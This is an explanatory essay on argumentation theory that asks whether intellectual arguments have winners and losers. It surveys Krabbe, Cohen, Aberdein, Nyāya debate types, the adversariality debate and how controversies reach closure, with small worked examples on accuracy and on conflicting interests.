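# Is intellectual argument a contest with winners and losers? How disagreements end and what they add to shared knowledge

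## What does it mean to win or lose an argument?

Intellectual argument is the practice of giving and answering reasons over a disputed claim. Scientists, philosophers, lawyers and voters all do it, and they often say afterwards that one side won and the other lost. But many disputes end when the parties compromise, find that they meant different things, or drop the matter, and sometimes both sides leave with a better view than they had before. Whether it makes sense to talk of winners and losers depends first on what people mean by "winning", and they use the word in at least two senses.

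The word "argument" also has two uses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Argument and Argumentation* (2021) distinguishes the product, a set of premises that support a conclusion, from the activity, in which people exchange reasons to defend or challenge a position. Only the activity has winners, because a product such as a textbook proof can be valid or invalid but has no opponent.

Two people disagree about a claim when they take different attitudes to it. In the simplest case, one accepts it and the other rejects it, though one of them may only doubt it. Often the difference is a matter of degree, which philosophers describe in terms of credence, a degree of belief expressed as a number from 0 (certainty that the claim is false) to 1 (certainty that it is true). If one person has a credence of 0.6 that it will rain tomorrow and another has a credence of 0.9, both think rain is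 more likely than not, but they disagree about how likely it is.

In a zero-sum contest, whatever one party gains, the other loses. Poker is the usual example, since the money on the table only changes hands. Trade is not zero-sum, because buyer and seller can both prefer what they get to what they give up. The question is whether an argument is more like poker or more like trade.

### Victory and benefit

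The argumentation theorist Erik Krabbe (2009), in *Winning and Losing for Arguers*, began with the dictionary and arrived at a general form for any statement that somebody has won:

> W defeats A in S and thus obtains B.

Winning involves a winner, an adversary, a struggle and a benefit at stake. The benefit may be territory in a war, acquittal or conviction in a lawsuit, or the stakes in a bet. For Krabbe, the benefit in a debate is acknowledged superiority, and in a discussion it is a verdict that the winner is right.

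The form combines two senses of "to win" that can also occur separately. In the victory sense, to win is to defeat an adversary, so if one party wins, the other loses. In the benefit sense, to win is to obtain something of value, which both parties can do. "Win-win situation" refers to benefits and "win-loss situation" refers to victory, so both can describe the same exchange. Suppose a supervisor finds a fatal gap in a student's proof a month before the thesis is due. The student has lost the argument over whether the proof works, but she has gained a month to fix it, and the supervisor has learned something about the problem. The distinction explains how Michael Gilbert, whom Krabbe quotes, could title a book *How to Win an Argument* and say in it that nobody really loses a creative argument.

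Winning a discussion can seem to bring little reward. In 1982 Krabbe and the logician Else Barth drew up rules for a formal kind of debate in which the loser must admit that the other side has won by rational means. Beyond that admission, the winner gets only the right to announce that the loser has lost, provided he adds that his adversary was rational at every stage. Krabbe still wants such small victories in the rules, because a person with a view to defend may turn to some other kind of struggle if discussion offers no prospect of winning.

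Somebody also has to award the victory. On 3 November 2006 the Dutch prime minister, Jan Peter Balkenende, met the leader of the Social Democrats, Wouter Bos, in a televised election debate, and Krabbe collected the verdicts. In a poll of 1,342 viewers, 50 per cent named Bos the winner and 46 per cent preferred Balkenende. Two broadcasters ran headlines to the effect that Bos had beaten him. A jury in the studio gave the debate to Balkenende, on the ground that he had made the more confident impression while Bos seemed stressed. (Even the viewers' verdict was close to a draw: in a random sample of that size, chance alone can produce a gap of four points.)

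Winning a debate cannot simply mean that more people say you won, because viewers would then be judging what other viewers thought, who would be doing the same, without end. Krabbe therefore supposes that viewers apply some standard of their own, probably a rhetorical one about how well each debater performed. Judges with other standards will reach other verdicts, so he concludes that a debate, unlike a match or a lawsuit, has a winner only relative to a particular group of evaluators. In everyday discussion, the standards are even less settled. Krabbe found an internet forum where one user reported that whoever corrects the other's grammar has lost by definition, a second replied that the loser is whoever made the mistake, and a third denied that talk of winning made sense at all.

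### Who won, if only the loser learned something?

In *For argument's sake*, a talk at Colby College, the philosopher Daniel Cohen (2013) points out that the person who loses an argument can be the one who benefits from it. He imagines someone who doubts a proposition, asks a believer for reasons, raises objections, receives a satisfactory answer to each, and is finally persuaded. People would usually say the believer won, even though he ends the day believing what he believed that morning. The doubter counts as the loser, despite being the only one to have made any cognitive gain. Cohen blames the habit of thinking of argument as war. As a teacher, he objects most to the way this habit equates learning with losing.

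It helps to score victory and accuracy separately. Suppose Ruth has credence 0.9 in a claim and Tom has credence 0.3. They argue, and Ruth persuades Tom to raise his credence to 0.9 while hers stays the same. For victory, Ruth scores +1 and Tom scores −1. A common measure of accuracy is the squared error, which is the square of the difference between the truth (1 if the claim is true, 0 if it is false) and the credence. An error of 0 is perfect, and 1 is the worst possible.

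| | Victory score | Squared error if the claim is true | Squared error if the claim is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth (stays at 0.9) | +1 | 0.01, unchanged | 0.81, unchanged |
| Tom (moves from 0.3 to 0.9) | −1 | falls from 0.49 to 0.01 | rises from 0.09 to 0.81 |

The victory scores sum to zero whether or not the claim is true, but the accuracy scores do not. If the claim is true, Tom's error shrinks by 0.48 and Ruth becomes no less accurate, so together they are better informed. If it is false, Tom's error grows by 0.72 and Ruth becomes no more accurate. In neither case does one person gain what the other loses, so the argument was not a zero-sum contest in terms of accuracy.

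The last column also shows what Cohen's telling of the puzzle leaves out. He describes the doubter's new belief as a great cognitive gain, and as far as accuracy goes this holds only if the belief is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions the danger: people who argue can end up with less accurate beliefs, because an argument may be both seductive and wrong. Nor can Tom consult his own confidence to find out which case he is in. If *p* is the probability that the claim is true, his expected gain in accuracy is

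0.48*p* − 0.72(1 − *p*) = 1.2*p* − 0.72.

With his old credence of 0.3 for *p*, the change of mind looks like a loss of 0.36. With his new credence of 0.9 it looks like a gain of 0.36. The break-even point is 0.6, midway between the two, so an onlooker should welcome Tom's conversion only if the evidence makes the claim more than 60 per cent likely. (Tom may have gained in another way: he now knows the objections and the replies, and a single credence does not measure that.)

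The hopeful half of Cohen's thought is very old. Epicurus held that the loser of a philosophical dispute gains more, insofar as he learns more. Open for Debate's *Epicurus on Losing Arguments* (2019), a post on a Cardiff University blog, accepts this, since anyone who runs out of replies has at least discovered that his view had weaker support than he thought. But the people who most need to see defeat this way are the least able to. Chess players hardly care which colour they get until the game begins, whereas arguers choose their side long before and may have built much of their lives on it. When such a person loses, he is apt to conclude that he defended the truth badly, and to keep his belief. Tom would then stay at 0.3 and take his −1 with no gain to offset it.

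### Real losers and mere losers

In "Arguments with Losers", a presidential address to the Florida Philosophical Association, Andrew Aberdein (2015) named the two cases in the table. He treats an argument as won when its audience is convinced. He sets aside arguments without an audience, because with only two people present it is hard to say whether either has met a standard for winning. Suppose Ruth and Tom argue in front of an audience, and Ruth convinces it. If she is right, she is a real winner and Tom a real loser, and both deserve the result. If she is wrong, she is a mere winner and Tom a mere loser, who lost despite having the better view. Aberdein thinks a good practice of argument keeps the number of mere losers as low as possible.

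Someone who loses an argument and changes his mind benefits if he deserved to lose, because he replaces a worse belief with a better one. If he lost despite holding the better belief, he ends up with a worse one, and may even thank his opponent for it.

For Aberdein, only error makes a person deserve to lose. He therefore counts Aristarchus, who lost to Ptolemy, as a mere loser, though an unusually prescient one, rather than someone who deserved to lose. Aristarchus put the sun at the centre of the heavens but had little evidence to offer, so one could say that he ought to have lost. A drawback of Aberdein's definition is that nobody present at an argument may be able to apply it. It took many centuries to find out that Aristarchus had not deserved to lose. A debater may also be right but win only by luck, because the opponent blundered or the audience was incompetent. Aberdein calls this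 a Gettier win, after Edmund Gettier, the philosopher known for his examples of beliefs that are true by accident. It is a real win, but it gives onlookers no reason to think that the winner is right.

Some philosophers would reject all these labels because they doubt that philosophical arguments have losers. Aberdein answers three versions of this doubt. One is the pessimist's claim that such arguments never end, so nobody wins or loses. Aberdein replies that many have ended, but people forget them or forget how hard the defeated side fought. A few holdouts do not keep a question open, any more than they do in natural science. He borrows examples from Timothy Williamson, who holds that technical work on truth and on possibility has made some once attractive positions untenable. He adds his own example of philosophers who argued against votes for women. That case shows that a side lost, but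 it hardly shows that argument defeated it. The technical cases are better evidence, and a few are enough to refute the claim that such arguments never end.

Daniel Dennett expressed a milder pessimism, complaining that people ignored his best arguments rather than rebutting them. Aberdein replies that if the arguments are unanswerable, those who ignore them have lost whether or not they admit it, and if they can be answered, somebody should answer them.

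Aberdein argues that someone who learns more from a defeat than he loses by it is a net winner overall, but has still lost the argument. An obituary of the philosopher of science Peter Lipton recalled that losing an argument to him was nearly always a pleasure, and that reason and truth were the only winners. Aberdein accepts this praise but does not agree with optimists who infer that everybody wins. He knows Krabbe's distinction and says that his own subject is victory alone, which is the first column of the table, while Krabbe considers the whole table, so the two do not really disagree here.

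The remaining objection is that "winning" and "losing" misdescribe what philosophers do, or should do. Cohen has proposed gentler pictures of argument, including a barn-raising, in which neighbours put up a building together. Aberdein finds these pictures attractive but says they prove too little, because philosophers have often argued as adversaries, with losers as the result, even if people can think of philosophy in other terms. Aberdein seems right that there are losers, but that does not settle whether a discipline is better off for having them.

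Cohen imagines an ageing chess grandmaster, in what may be his last chance at the championship, who sees his young opponent about to make a bad move and whispers to her that she has a stronger one. This is admirable, but it throws the game. A philosopher who points out a better argument to an opponent isn't foolish in the same way, and Cohen concludes that competitive sport is a poor model for argument. Aberdein instead traces the difference to the fact that chess has no truth of the matter beyond the result, which makes every loser at chess a real loser. In philosophy, someone who beats a bad version of the opposing view risks becoming a mere winner, which rules out being a real winner. So even an arguer who cares only about winning has reason to help the other side, as long as he wants the kind of win that depends on being right.

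Aberdein therefore advises treating real losers decently, as a way to have fewer mere losers. If losing damages people's standing or comfort too much, those who are wrong will try to win by any means, and whenever they succeed, they make a mere loser of someone who was right.

### The same distinction in Greece and India

Ancient writers on debate distinguished arguing for victory from arguing for something that both sides want. In the eighth book of the *Topics*, Aristotle gives instructions for a kind of discussion that his readers knew well but that has since died out. A questioner poses a problem, such as whether virtue is teachable, and an answerer picks a side. The questioner then tries to deduce the opposite from premises that the answerer grants, and refutes the answerer if he succeeds.

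This sounds like a contest, and some of the advice is deceptive. Krabbe discusses it in a chapter of *Rhetoric and Argumentation in the Beginning of the XXIst Century*, edited by Ribeiro. The questioner should ask for his premises out of order so that the answerer cannot see where they lead, occasionally object to his own argument to lull suspicion, and add irrelevant points. Yet the advice also requires the answerer to cooperate. He should grant any premise that is more acceptable than the questioner's intended conclusion and refuse any that is less so. He must therefore help build a good argument against his own thesis, if there is one.

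In *Topics*, Aristotle treats argument as a shared task and says that whoever hinders it, as questioner or answerer, is a bad partner. He makes an exception for "mere contestants", who cannot both reach their goal because only one of them can win. Elsewhere in the book, he says that if a position leads to absurd consequences, the answerer should make it appear that the fault lies with the position and not with him. A person can therefore fail to save a thesis and still have answered well. Krabbe reads Aristotle as putting the shared task first while still allowing for the wish to win. He quotes the scholar Marta Wlodarczyk, who thinks this wish can spur each party to do the shared task better than the other.

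The Nyāya school in India, which studied logic and the sources of knowledge, sorted debates into three kinds (Keating 2021, *The Pragma-Dialectics of Dispassionate Discourse*). In discussion (*vāda*), one party asserts a thesis and the other denies it, and both use only rational methods because they want the truth. In disputation (*jalpa*), they also take opposite sides, but they want to win and may use tricks, such as an objection that twists the opponent's words. In wrangling (*vitaṇḍā*), the second party only attacks and defends no thesis of his own.

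The school saw a limited use for the two lower kinds of debate. Prets (2003) reports in *Parley reason and rejoinder* that the founding text, the *Nyāya-sūtra*, compares them to the thorny branches that a grower lays over seedlings. Debaters were supposed to use them to protect a truth they already possessed, not to acquire knowledge. But the same methods can protect a falsehood just as well. A trick that defeats a sophist will also defeat an honest critic who is right, and then the debater is a mere winner in Aberdein's sense.

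Nyāya authors also considered what should count as losing. Their manuals listed "points of defeat", faults that cost a debater the match, and a debater could win by forcing the opponent into one. In the ninth century, Jayanta Bhaṭṭa shortened the list for truth-seeking discussion. Keating explains that an opponent's momentary embarrassment or failure to think of a reply is no reason to declare victory. Only faults that bear on the argument itself matter, which rules out some unfair ways of beating a person who is right. If one party makes an accidental slip, the other should point it out for the sake of the subject and then carry on.

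### Six kinds of dialogue

Modern argumentation theory divides dialogues more finely. Douglas Walton classified them by their goals, and he and Krabbe developed the scheme in a 1995 book. Prakken's *Models of Persuasion Dialogue* lists six types and their aims. Krabbe's chapter in Ribeiro's volume roughly estimates how much cooperation each type requires.

| Type of dialogue | Aim | Cooperation |
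|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | To resolve a difference of opinion | Medium |
| Negotiation | To resolve a conflict of interest by reaching a deal | Medium |
| Information seeking | To pass information from one party to another | High |
| Deliberation | To decide on a course of action | High |
| Inquiry | To increase knowledge and agreement | High |
| Quarrel (eristic dialogue) | To fight with words in place of blows | Low |

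A single conversation can move between the types. A committee deliberating about a new road may find that its members disagree about how much traffic the road would bring, and switch to persuasion for the next half hour. Whether the argument is a contest may therefore change during the meeting.

Of the six types of dialogue, Prakken singles out persuasion as zero-sum, at least between two people, and he suggests that this may be the main thing that distinguishes it from information seeking, deliberation and inquiry. This follows from how he defines the outcome. Each party has commitments, the claims it has publicly bound itself to. A winner must end the dialogue without having changed its point of view, at most one side gives up, and wherever there is a winner there is also a loser. In his example, Paul claims that his car is safe because it has an airbag. Olga grants the airbag but cites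 newspaper reports of airbags that inflate without cause. Paul answers that newspapers are unreliable on technical matters. Olga leaves that reply unanswered and argues instead that the car's top speed is very high. Paul withdraws his claim, and Olga wins by the rules of what Prakken calls pure persuasion.

Other rules would let a third party decide. In a criminal trial, the court can convict a suspect who maintains his innocence to the end, so a party can lose without conceding anything. Either way, the outcome depends on moves that other people can observe. Prakken notes that commitments need not match beliefs. Paul, for example, may have withdrawn his claim because he was tired of the subject. Prakken's definition therefore makes persuasion zero-sum in wins and losses, but leaves open whether Paul now has a more accurate opinion of his car.

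## Is every argument a fight between opponents?

People who argue borrow much of their vocabulary from war. They defend positions, shoot down objections and look for a killer argument. In *Metaphors We Live By* (1980), the linguist George Lakoff and the philosopher Mark Johnson claimed that people understand argument through the metaphor "argument is war", and that this influences how they argue as well as how they talk about it. They also thought people could use other metaphors, which would mean that an argument doesn't have to be a fight.

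In *Argument is War... and War is Hell* (1995), Cohen considered the harm the war metaphor does in a classroom. The losers are humiliated, and some turn away from education for good. The harm to the winners is easier to overlook. They learn that cleverness is rewarded more than understanding, and may end up "proficient, pedantic and petty". A debate also needs sides, so a teacher who stages one has to reduce a complicated question to two positions before anyone has spoken. Preparing to attack a view may also make it harder for a student to understand, if understanding it takes a sympathetic reading.

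Besides the barn-raising, Cohen suggested thinking of argument as diplomatic negotiation, growth, metamorphosis, cross-pollination, brainstorming or "reciprocal reading", in which a reader argues alongside an author rather than against him. He also showed how easy such metaphors are to invent by making up thirteen from road traffic alone, including gridlock, detours and merging lanes, and then explaining how arguments resemble road kill. He doubted that any single metaphor could fit every argument and recommended using many. But if almost anything can be made to look like an argument, the war and barn-raising metaphors are both poor evidence of whether arguments are contests or cooperation.

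Lakoff and Johnson's claim is partly about cause and effect, so it needs evidence that war talk changes behaviour. Aberdein cites a study by David Hauser and Norbert Schwarz, who found that describing cancer as an enemy weakened some of people's intentions to take preventive steps and strengthened none. This shows that martial language can backfire in health advice, but its effect in seminars may be different.

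The philosopher Scott Aikin defended the war and sport metaphors in 2011. He pointed out that people can wage war justly or unjustly, so the language of war helps describe what has gone wrong when an arguer misbehaves. Athletes also compete, but within rules they have all accepted. Aikin added that argument replaces violence with words. He does see a use for the gentler metaphors, which can restrain arguers who want to win above all else. His defense is a good answer to the complaint that war talk makes people nasty. It does less to answer Cohen's other complaint, that the metaphor equates learning with losing, because even a just war has a losing side.

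*Missed Opportunities In Argument Evaluation* (2014) includes Cohen's story of a grandmaster who warns his rival of a bad move, which was meant to show that sport is also a poor model. Aberdein responds by keeping the contest but making being right a condition of the prize. He also doubts that less opposition would make philosophers behave better. He retells Norman Swartz's story of a man at a philosophy conference in 1965 who told the speaker what he should have said, and added that he would then leave because he did not care about the reply. For Aberdein, the man was at his worst when he was least adversarial, since he refused to go on arguing. But the critics of adversarial argument do not recommend walking out, and cooperation would have required the man to stay and listen, just as a fair contest would.

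### Moulton and the adversary method

Argumentation theorists use the word "adversariality" for the degree to which arguers act as opponents, though they disagree about what makes someone an opponent. Much of their debate goes back to a 1983 essay in which the philosopher Janice Moulton criticized what she called the adversary paradigm. Its followers believe the best way to test any philosophical position is for a proponent to state it and an opponent to look for a counterexample.

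Moulton thought that this procedure had crowded out others. It suits questions with two clear sides, so philosophers neglect questions that have no obvious opponent. It directs attention to isolated claims and away from the larger inquiry that gave them their point. Counterexamples are also easy to produce and to count, which makes them a convenient measure of ability even when they do little to build a better theory. Edmund Gettier's examples, for instance, refuted the view that knowledge is simply justified true belief, but did not establish what knowledge is. (They also prompted decades of attempts to find out, so refutation is not always sterile.)

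Her other complaint was about who gets to take part. People tend to accept aggression from men and expect politeness from women. If success in philosophy takes aggression, a polite woman goes unheard and people disapprove of an aggressive one.

Neither complaint implies that all arguments are fights. In *Adversariality and Argumentation*, Casey (2020) interprets Moulton as saying that some kinds of argument are adversarial, and that problems start when people assume all argument is like this. A more basic question is whether two people become opponents simply by arguing.

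### From a belief to an opponent

Trudy Govier thought that in one sense they do. In *The Philosophy of Argument* (1999), she tried to derive the opposition from the mere holding of a view. In slightly shortened form, her derivation runs:

1. I hold X.
2. So I think X is correct.
3. So I think not-X is incorrect.
4. So I think that anyone who holds not-X is mistaken.
5. If I have to argue for X, I will thereby argue against not-X.
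6. So those who hold not-X are my opponents, as far as X and my argument for it are concerned.

Govier marked the last two steps with question marks, but critics have criticized the earlier ones too. Hundleby (2013), in *Aggression, Politeness and Abstract Adversaries*, objects to the move from step 1 to step 2 because people hold many beliefs they have never noticed, let alone judged correct. The move to step 3 has a similar flaw. Students in a first logic course often fail to see that two sentences are equivalent, and they can accept one without thinking about the other.

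Casey accepts these points and thinks Govier's early steps make more sense if they are about public commitments rather than beliefs. Someone who commits to X is also committed to rejecting not-X, whether or not they have thought about it. But Casey concludes that the derivation still fails, because it then yields only a relation between claims, and Govier needs a relation between people.

Step 5 is true but establishes little. An argument for X is always an argument against not-X, but the person on the other side usually believes something more definite. If one doctor thinks a rash is an allergy and another thinks it is an infection, at most one of them is right, and both may be wrong. The first doctor may therefore refute the second without showing that the rash is an allergy. Hundleby points out more generally that people who disagree often hold contrary views like these, and that each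 of them has to give positive reasons for her own.

The philosopher Phyllis Rooney (2010) objected to the inference that someone who is wrong about a claim is therefore an opponent. Logic already has words for the relation between the claims, such as "contradictory" and "inconsistent", and in her view that relation doesn't require the people to be enemies. She thinks people who argue to find the truth are partners. Her objection seems right. If "opponent" in step 6 means only "someone who holds not-X", the step adds nothing. If it means someone whose success would be my failure, the step does not follow, because an engineer who believes a bridge is unsafe may be delighted when a colleague proves her wrong.

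The derivation also leaves out people who merely doubt X, although they are often the ones an arguer most wants to persuade. Aikin's *Fallacy Theory, the Negativity Problem, and Minimal Dialectical Adversariality* offers a modified version that includes them. According to Bernache Maldonado's *Argumentation, Cooperation, and Disagreement* (2025), Aikin holds that anyone who argues for a claim treats it as at least potentially controversial, and so addresses people who deny or doubt it, or who might. This means the opponent may be imaginary, in which case there is hardly anyone to lose the argument.

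Govier called the opposition in her derivation "minimal adversariality" and distinguished it from "ancillary adversariality", which includes rudeness, name-calling, dogmatism and failure to listen. Arguers can do without the ancillary kind. She thought the minimal kind was unavoidable and even valuable, because offering reasons to someone who disagrees shows respect for that person's intellect.

Rooney and Hundleby doubt that the two kinds stay apart in practice, since people who regard an argument as a contest are likely to make it one. Govier later distinguished between opposing a claim and opposing a person. In a 2021 statement about claims, which Bernache Maldonado quotes, she says that whoever supports one claim with reasons denies others, and she calls this the "necessarily adversarial element" in argument. Few of her critics would deny that claims conflict. Sharon Bailin and Mark Battersby,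 who reject the adversarial picture, still describe argument as a confrontation of ideas. They add that arguers who take the alternatives seriously, and will change their minds if the reasoning requires it, are working together and are not opponents.

### Can an argument be adversarial when both sides agree?

Casey reaches Govier's conclusion by a different argument. He first sets aside what he calls adversariality of interest, in which two people want something they cannot both have, such as the last parking space. True beliefs are different, because one person can hold a true belief without stopping anyone else from holding it. People do argue for status or bragging rights, but Casey thinks this does not make argument adversarial, just as a baking competition does not make eating cookies adversarial.

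Casey then defines an adversarial interaction as one in which each party tries to impose a result on the other or to frustrate the other's attempt to do so. Its distinguishing feature is that something happens to a person independently of his will. He counts argument as adversarial because people can't choose what they believe. If he offers his readers an ice cream to believe that 5 + 4 = 11, they can say they believe it, but they can't actually believe it. Good evidence, by contrast, leaves a person with no choice but to change his mind.

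Changing one's mind can also cause embarrassment, strain friendships and require revising other beliefs that no longer fit. Since an arguer can impose these burdens on an ally too, Casey concludes that even argument between people who agree is adversarial. His example is propaganda on social media, which uses people's existing opinions to push them further in the same direction.

Robert Nozick had worried about the same power. In a passage Cohen quotes, Nozick imagines arguments so strong that anyone who rejects the conclusion dies, and asks whether forcing people to believe things is a nice way to behave. Casey answers that reasons may be the least invasive way we have to change a belief. He also distinguishes what happens against a person's will from what happens without their consent. A chess player, for example, loses pieces against her will, but she consented to the game.

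Bernache Maldonado replies that resistance comes from disagreement, not from lack of control. When a reliable friend tells you that the shop is shut, you acquire a belief you did not choose, and you do not mind. Likewise, a surgeon operates on an unconscious patient, who cannot will anything, without being the patient's adversary. Casey's argument shows that arguers affect each other in ways that neither controls, but they would be adversaries only if the effect also went against something one of them wants. His list of the drawbacks of changing a belief is more useful, because it explains why people so often want to keep the beliefs they have.

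### Opponents with clashing interests

The philosopher Catarina Dutilh Novaes starts from what people want. On her definition, A and B are adversaries if they meet two conditions:

- A has an interest and B has an interest that cannot both be satisfied, or the more one is satisfied, the less the other is.
- Both of them actively pursue these interests.

An interest here is a state of affairs that someone wishes to bring about. The definition does not require selfishness, since two charities can compete for the same donation. It also makes adversariality relative to a particular pair of interests, so two people can be adversaries in one matter and allies in another. (She allows that there may be other ways of being adversaries, so the conditions are sufficient but perhaps not necessary.)

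She distinguishes three forms of cooperation. In egoistic cooperation, each party pursues its own interest, and the interests are similar enough for both to benefit. In joint cooperation, the parties pursue a single common interest that they can achieve only, or best, by acting together. In altruistic cooperation, the interests conflict, but one party stops pursuing its own and helps the other.

Suppose Ana and Ben are writing a mathematics paper together, and Ana says that Ben's proof of a lemma has a gap. Ben disagrees. The argument may be fierce, but both want the paper to contain a correct proof. Their interests don't conflict, so they are cooperating, and Ana's objection serves Ben's purpose even if it turns out to be wrong. If each of them also wants to be the first-named author, they are adversaries about that, and the danger is that Ben will defend a bad proof to protect his claim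 to the credit.

Suppose Carla and Dev have applied for a foundation's only grant this year. They cannot both receive it, and each wants it. These two conditions make them adversaries, even if they agree about every scientific question and have never spoken. When Carla tells the panel that Dev's sample is too small, her objection may be sound and Dev may learn from it, but if it persuades the panel, it also helps to cost him the money. If the foundation funds a second grant, the first condition fails, and if Dev withdraws, the second fails. Either change would stop them being adversaries without changing anyone's opinion about the science.

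The rival definitions give different verdicts on these cases.

| | What makes people adversaries | Co-authors who disagree about a proof | Grant rivals who agree about the science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Govier's minimal adversariality | One holds X and the other holds not-X | Yes | No |
| Casey's adversarial interaction | One tries to impose a result, such as a belief, on the other | Yes | Only if they start arguing |
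| Dutilh Novaes | Both pursue interests that clash | Not by this test | Yes |

Govier and Dutilh Novaes disagree about both cases because they use the same word for different relations. Dutilh Novaes's definition is more useful for deciding whether an argument is a zero-sum contest, because it depends directly on whether one person's gain is the other's loss. It also shows that arguing did not make either pair adversaries, since Ana and Ben are not adversaries at all, and Carla and Dev already were before they argued.

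### When should an argument be adversarial?

In his defence of the war metaphors, Aikin argued that the force of an exchange should stay in proportion and that arguers need techniques to stop it from escalating. Dutilh Novaes develops this into a rule of proportional adversariality, under which an argument should be about as adversarial as the parties' existing conflict of interests. An argument can therefore be too adversarial or not adversarial enough, and which of these is the problem depends partly on its aim. She discusses three aims and thinks none is more fundamental than the others.

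Scientists compete for jobs, money and the credit for being first, so they are often adversaries. But they also share an interest in finding things out, and a scientist who examines a colleague's claim severely may be serving that interest. Dutilh Novaes therefore recommends keeping the criticism and restraining the rivalry. She models mathematical proof as a dialogue in which a sceptic helps a prover by objecting. She admits that she has not refuted the opposite view that competition between self-interested scientists produces good science overall.

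Another aim is consensus, which groups need when they have to act together. Exchanging reasons works well for this when everyone would benefit from a good decision, but she expects argument to push people further apart when their interests clash.

The remaining aim is to manage conflict without necessarily ending it. She draws on the political theorist Chantal Mouffe, who thinks conflict is permanent in any free society. For Mouffe, the task of democratic politics is to turn enemies into adversaries, and argument is one way to do this. People want to destroy an enemy, but they fight an adversary's ideas while accepting the adversary's right to defend them.

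Enforced politeness can therefore do harm. Suppose a landlord has left the heating broken for six weeks and opens a meeting with his tenants by asking everybody to stay calm and constructive. He can then avoid answering a tenant's complaint by objecting to her tone whenever she raises her voice. The meeting looks cooperative, but the clash of interests remains, and leaving it unmentioned hurts only the tenants. Dutilh Novaes argues that rules of civility tend to exclude people who have good reason to be angry and people whose way of speaking doesn't match what the powerful regard as reasonable. Hundleby raises a related worry that, because people hold women to stricter standards of politeness, demanding it of everyone can silence women in particular.

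Dutilh Novaes therefore partly disagrees with the feminist critics who want less adversarial argument, though she shares their concern that aggression drives people out. As a rule of thumb, she suggests that the more powerful side should hold back and the weaker side may be more forceful. The rule is easy to apply to the landlord but harder to apply when each side sincerely believes it is the weaker one, as often happens in politics.

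### Does the case against adversariality refute itself?

In 2021 Aikin accused the non-adversarialists, who deny that argument is adversarial by nature, of arguing adversarially themselves. His charge rests on the theory that reasons are contrastive, meaning that a reason for something is always a reason for it instead of something else. The philosopher Serhij Kiš illustrates this theory with a choice of dinner in his 2025 reply, *Arguments for Non-adversariality are not Self-refuting*. If someone had vegan pizza yesterday, that is a reason to have a burger tonight instead of another vegan pizza, but not a reason to have a burger instead of vegan pasta.

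Aikin argues that if every reason favours one option against another, anyone who gives reasons takes part in a competition between positions. Non-adversarialists' reasons for their view are also reasons against his, so by his account they argue adversarially even while denying that they have to. Aikin reports, with some irony, that he has been on the receiving end of "cross pollinations" that felt thoroughly adversarial. But he does not consider the charge fatal, and says it shows at best that it is odd for non-adversarialists to argue against a rival view.

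Kiš separates two versions of the charge. If it is about behaviour, it shows at most that some non-adversarialists don't follow their own advice, and they may still be right, just as a smoker who warns others about smoking may be. The other version is about the nature of reasons, and Kiš concedes that it succeeds against anyone who sets out to defeat adversarialism. But he thinks that some authors, such as Katharina Stevens, don't set out to do that. Stevens holds that a good arguer needs both cooperative and adversarial styles. Faced with a weak objection, a perfect cooperator would help to improve it, while a perfect adversary would point out its flaws. Nobody can give priority to both at once, so the arguer has to judge which the situation calls for. Stevens recommends cooperation while the parties still misunderstand each other, and opposition once they understand each other well. Kiš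 concludes that a view like hers lets both camps win.

This reply concedes too much. Stevens's view also has rivals, and her reasons for combining the two styles are reasons against using only one. If contrastive reasons made every argument adversarial, hers would be adversarial too. Aikin's charge is weak where it moves from competing positions to competing people. Someone choosing dinner alone weighs the burger against the pizza without having an opponent. Bailin and Battersby can therefore give reasons against adversarialism without contradicting themselves, because they deny only that people who hold conflicting ideas have to be opponents.

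### Arguing in order to act together

Bernache Maldonado argues that the main function of argument is to coordinate collective action, where a function is a benefit that explains why people keep up a practice. Argument can provide this benefit when people need or want to cooperate and are also free to dissent. People who disagree could ignore each other if they had no need to cooperate, and one of them would give the orders if the others weren't free to dissent.

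In his example, a family cleans the house together every Sunday morning, but one Sunday the daughter wants to go out with her friends. If her parents allow no questions, she can only obey or rebel. If they tolerate some dissent, she can give them reasons and offer to do her share later. Her parents may then use their own judgement and change their minds, which force would not have achieved, and the family stays on good terms.

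On this account, arguers usually disagree as partners. Bernache Maldonado compares them to two people playing chess on the same side who disagree about the next move. He adds that their disagreement doesn't have to be about facts. A family can agree on how dirty the house is and still disagree about what is fair, and people who agree about the effects of a vaccine may disagree about whether they have a duty to take it. He therefore denies that the main purpose of argument is to find the truth, though he accepts that it can be in science or journalism. Dutilh Novaes claims that conflict is a permanent part of human life. Bernache Maldonado answers that people cooperate far more than they fight, including with strangers whose work they rely on every day.

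He presents this as a hypothesis about history, and says that testing it properly would take a great deal of evidence about how the practice developed. Even if it is true, it would not show that any particular argument is cooperative, because people can use a practice for purposes other than the one that keeps it going.

He also claims that people cannot be both adversaries and allies about the same situation, but his own example counts against this. The daughter wants to be out on Sunday morning and her parents want her at home, so on Dutilh Novaes's definition they are adversaries about that morning. They are also allies, because they all want a clean house and a peaceful family. Their argument succeeds because it shows which of these interests matter most to each of them. If the parents mainly want everyone to do a fair share, the daughter can clean in the evening and both sides get what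 they want. Carla and Dev could not settle their conflict that way, because each wants the grant itself, and there is only one.

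## How do intellectual disagreements end?

The panel that chooses between Carla and Dev will end their contest when it awards the grant. Most disagreements in research have no panel and no deadline. Some stop because one side runs out of replies, some because an authority steps in, and some because everyone who cared about the question has retired. Closure is the ending of a controversy, however it happens. In *Scientific Controversies* (1987), Engelhardt and Caplan gathered scholars from the sciences and the humanities to study closure, and two of the contributors listed the ways it comes about.

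### Two lists of endings

Beauchamp (1987), in *Ethical Theory and the Problem of Closure*, wanted to know whether ethical theory could close controversial moral problems. He complained that the ordinary word "closure" covers both a final resolution and a mere stop that falls short of the truth. His list separates five cases:

- Sound argument: somebody reaches the correct position, which shows the opposing views to be incorrect.
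- Consensus: people come to agree that one position is best, but by some route other than a sound argument, a procedure or a negotiation.
- Procedure: a formal process, such as a vote or a court ruling, ends the discussion.
- Natural death: interest gradually fades.
- Negotiation: the parties deliberately arrange a settlement that all of them accept and that is morally unobjectionable.

The philosopher of science Ernan McMullin distinguished three ways a disagreement can end. In a resolution, the participants agree on the merits of the case, judging by what they take to be the standard kinds of evidence and reasoning. In a closure, a term he used more narrowly than other writers, something other than evidence stops the argument, such as the power of the state, the loss of anywhere to publish, or a participant's pride, ambition or laziness. In an abandonment, people lose interest.

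McMullin's second category includes very different endings. The Soviet government stopped an argument in 1948 by backing Trofim Lysenko against the geneticists, and a committee can stop one by taking a fair vote after hearing everyone. Neither ending is an agreement on the merits, but only the first involved silencing people. Beauchamp's list does better here because it has separate categories for fair procedures and honest bargains.

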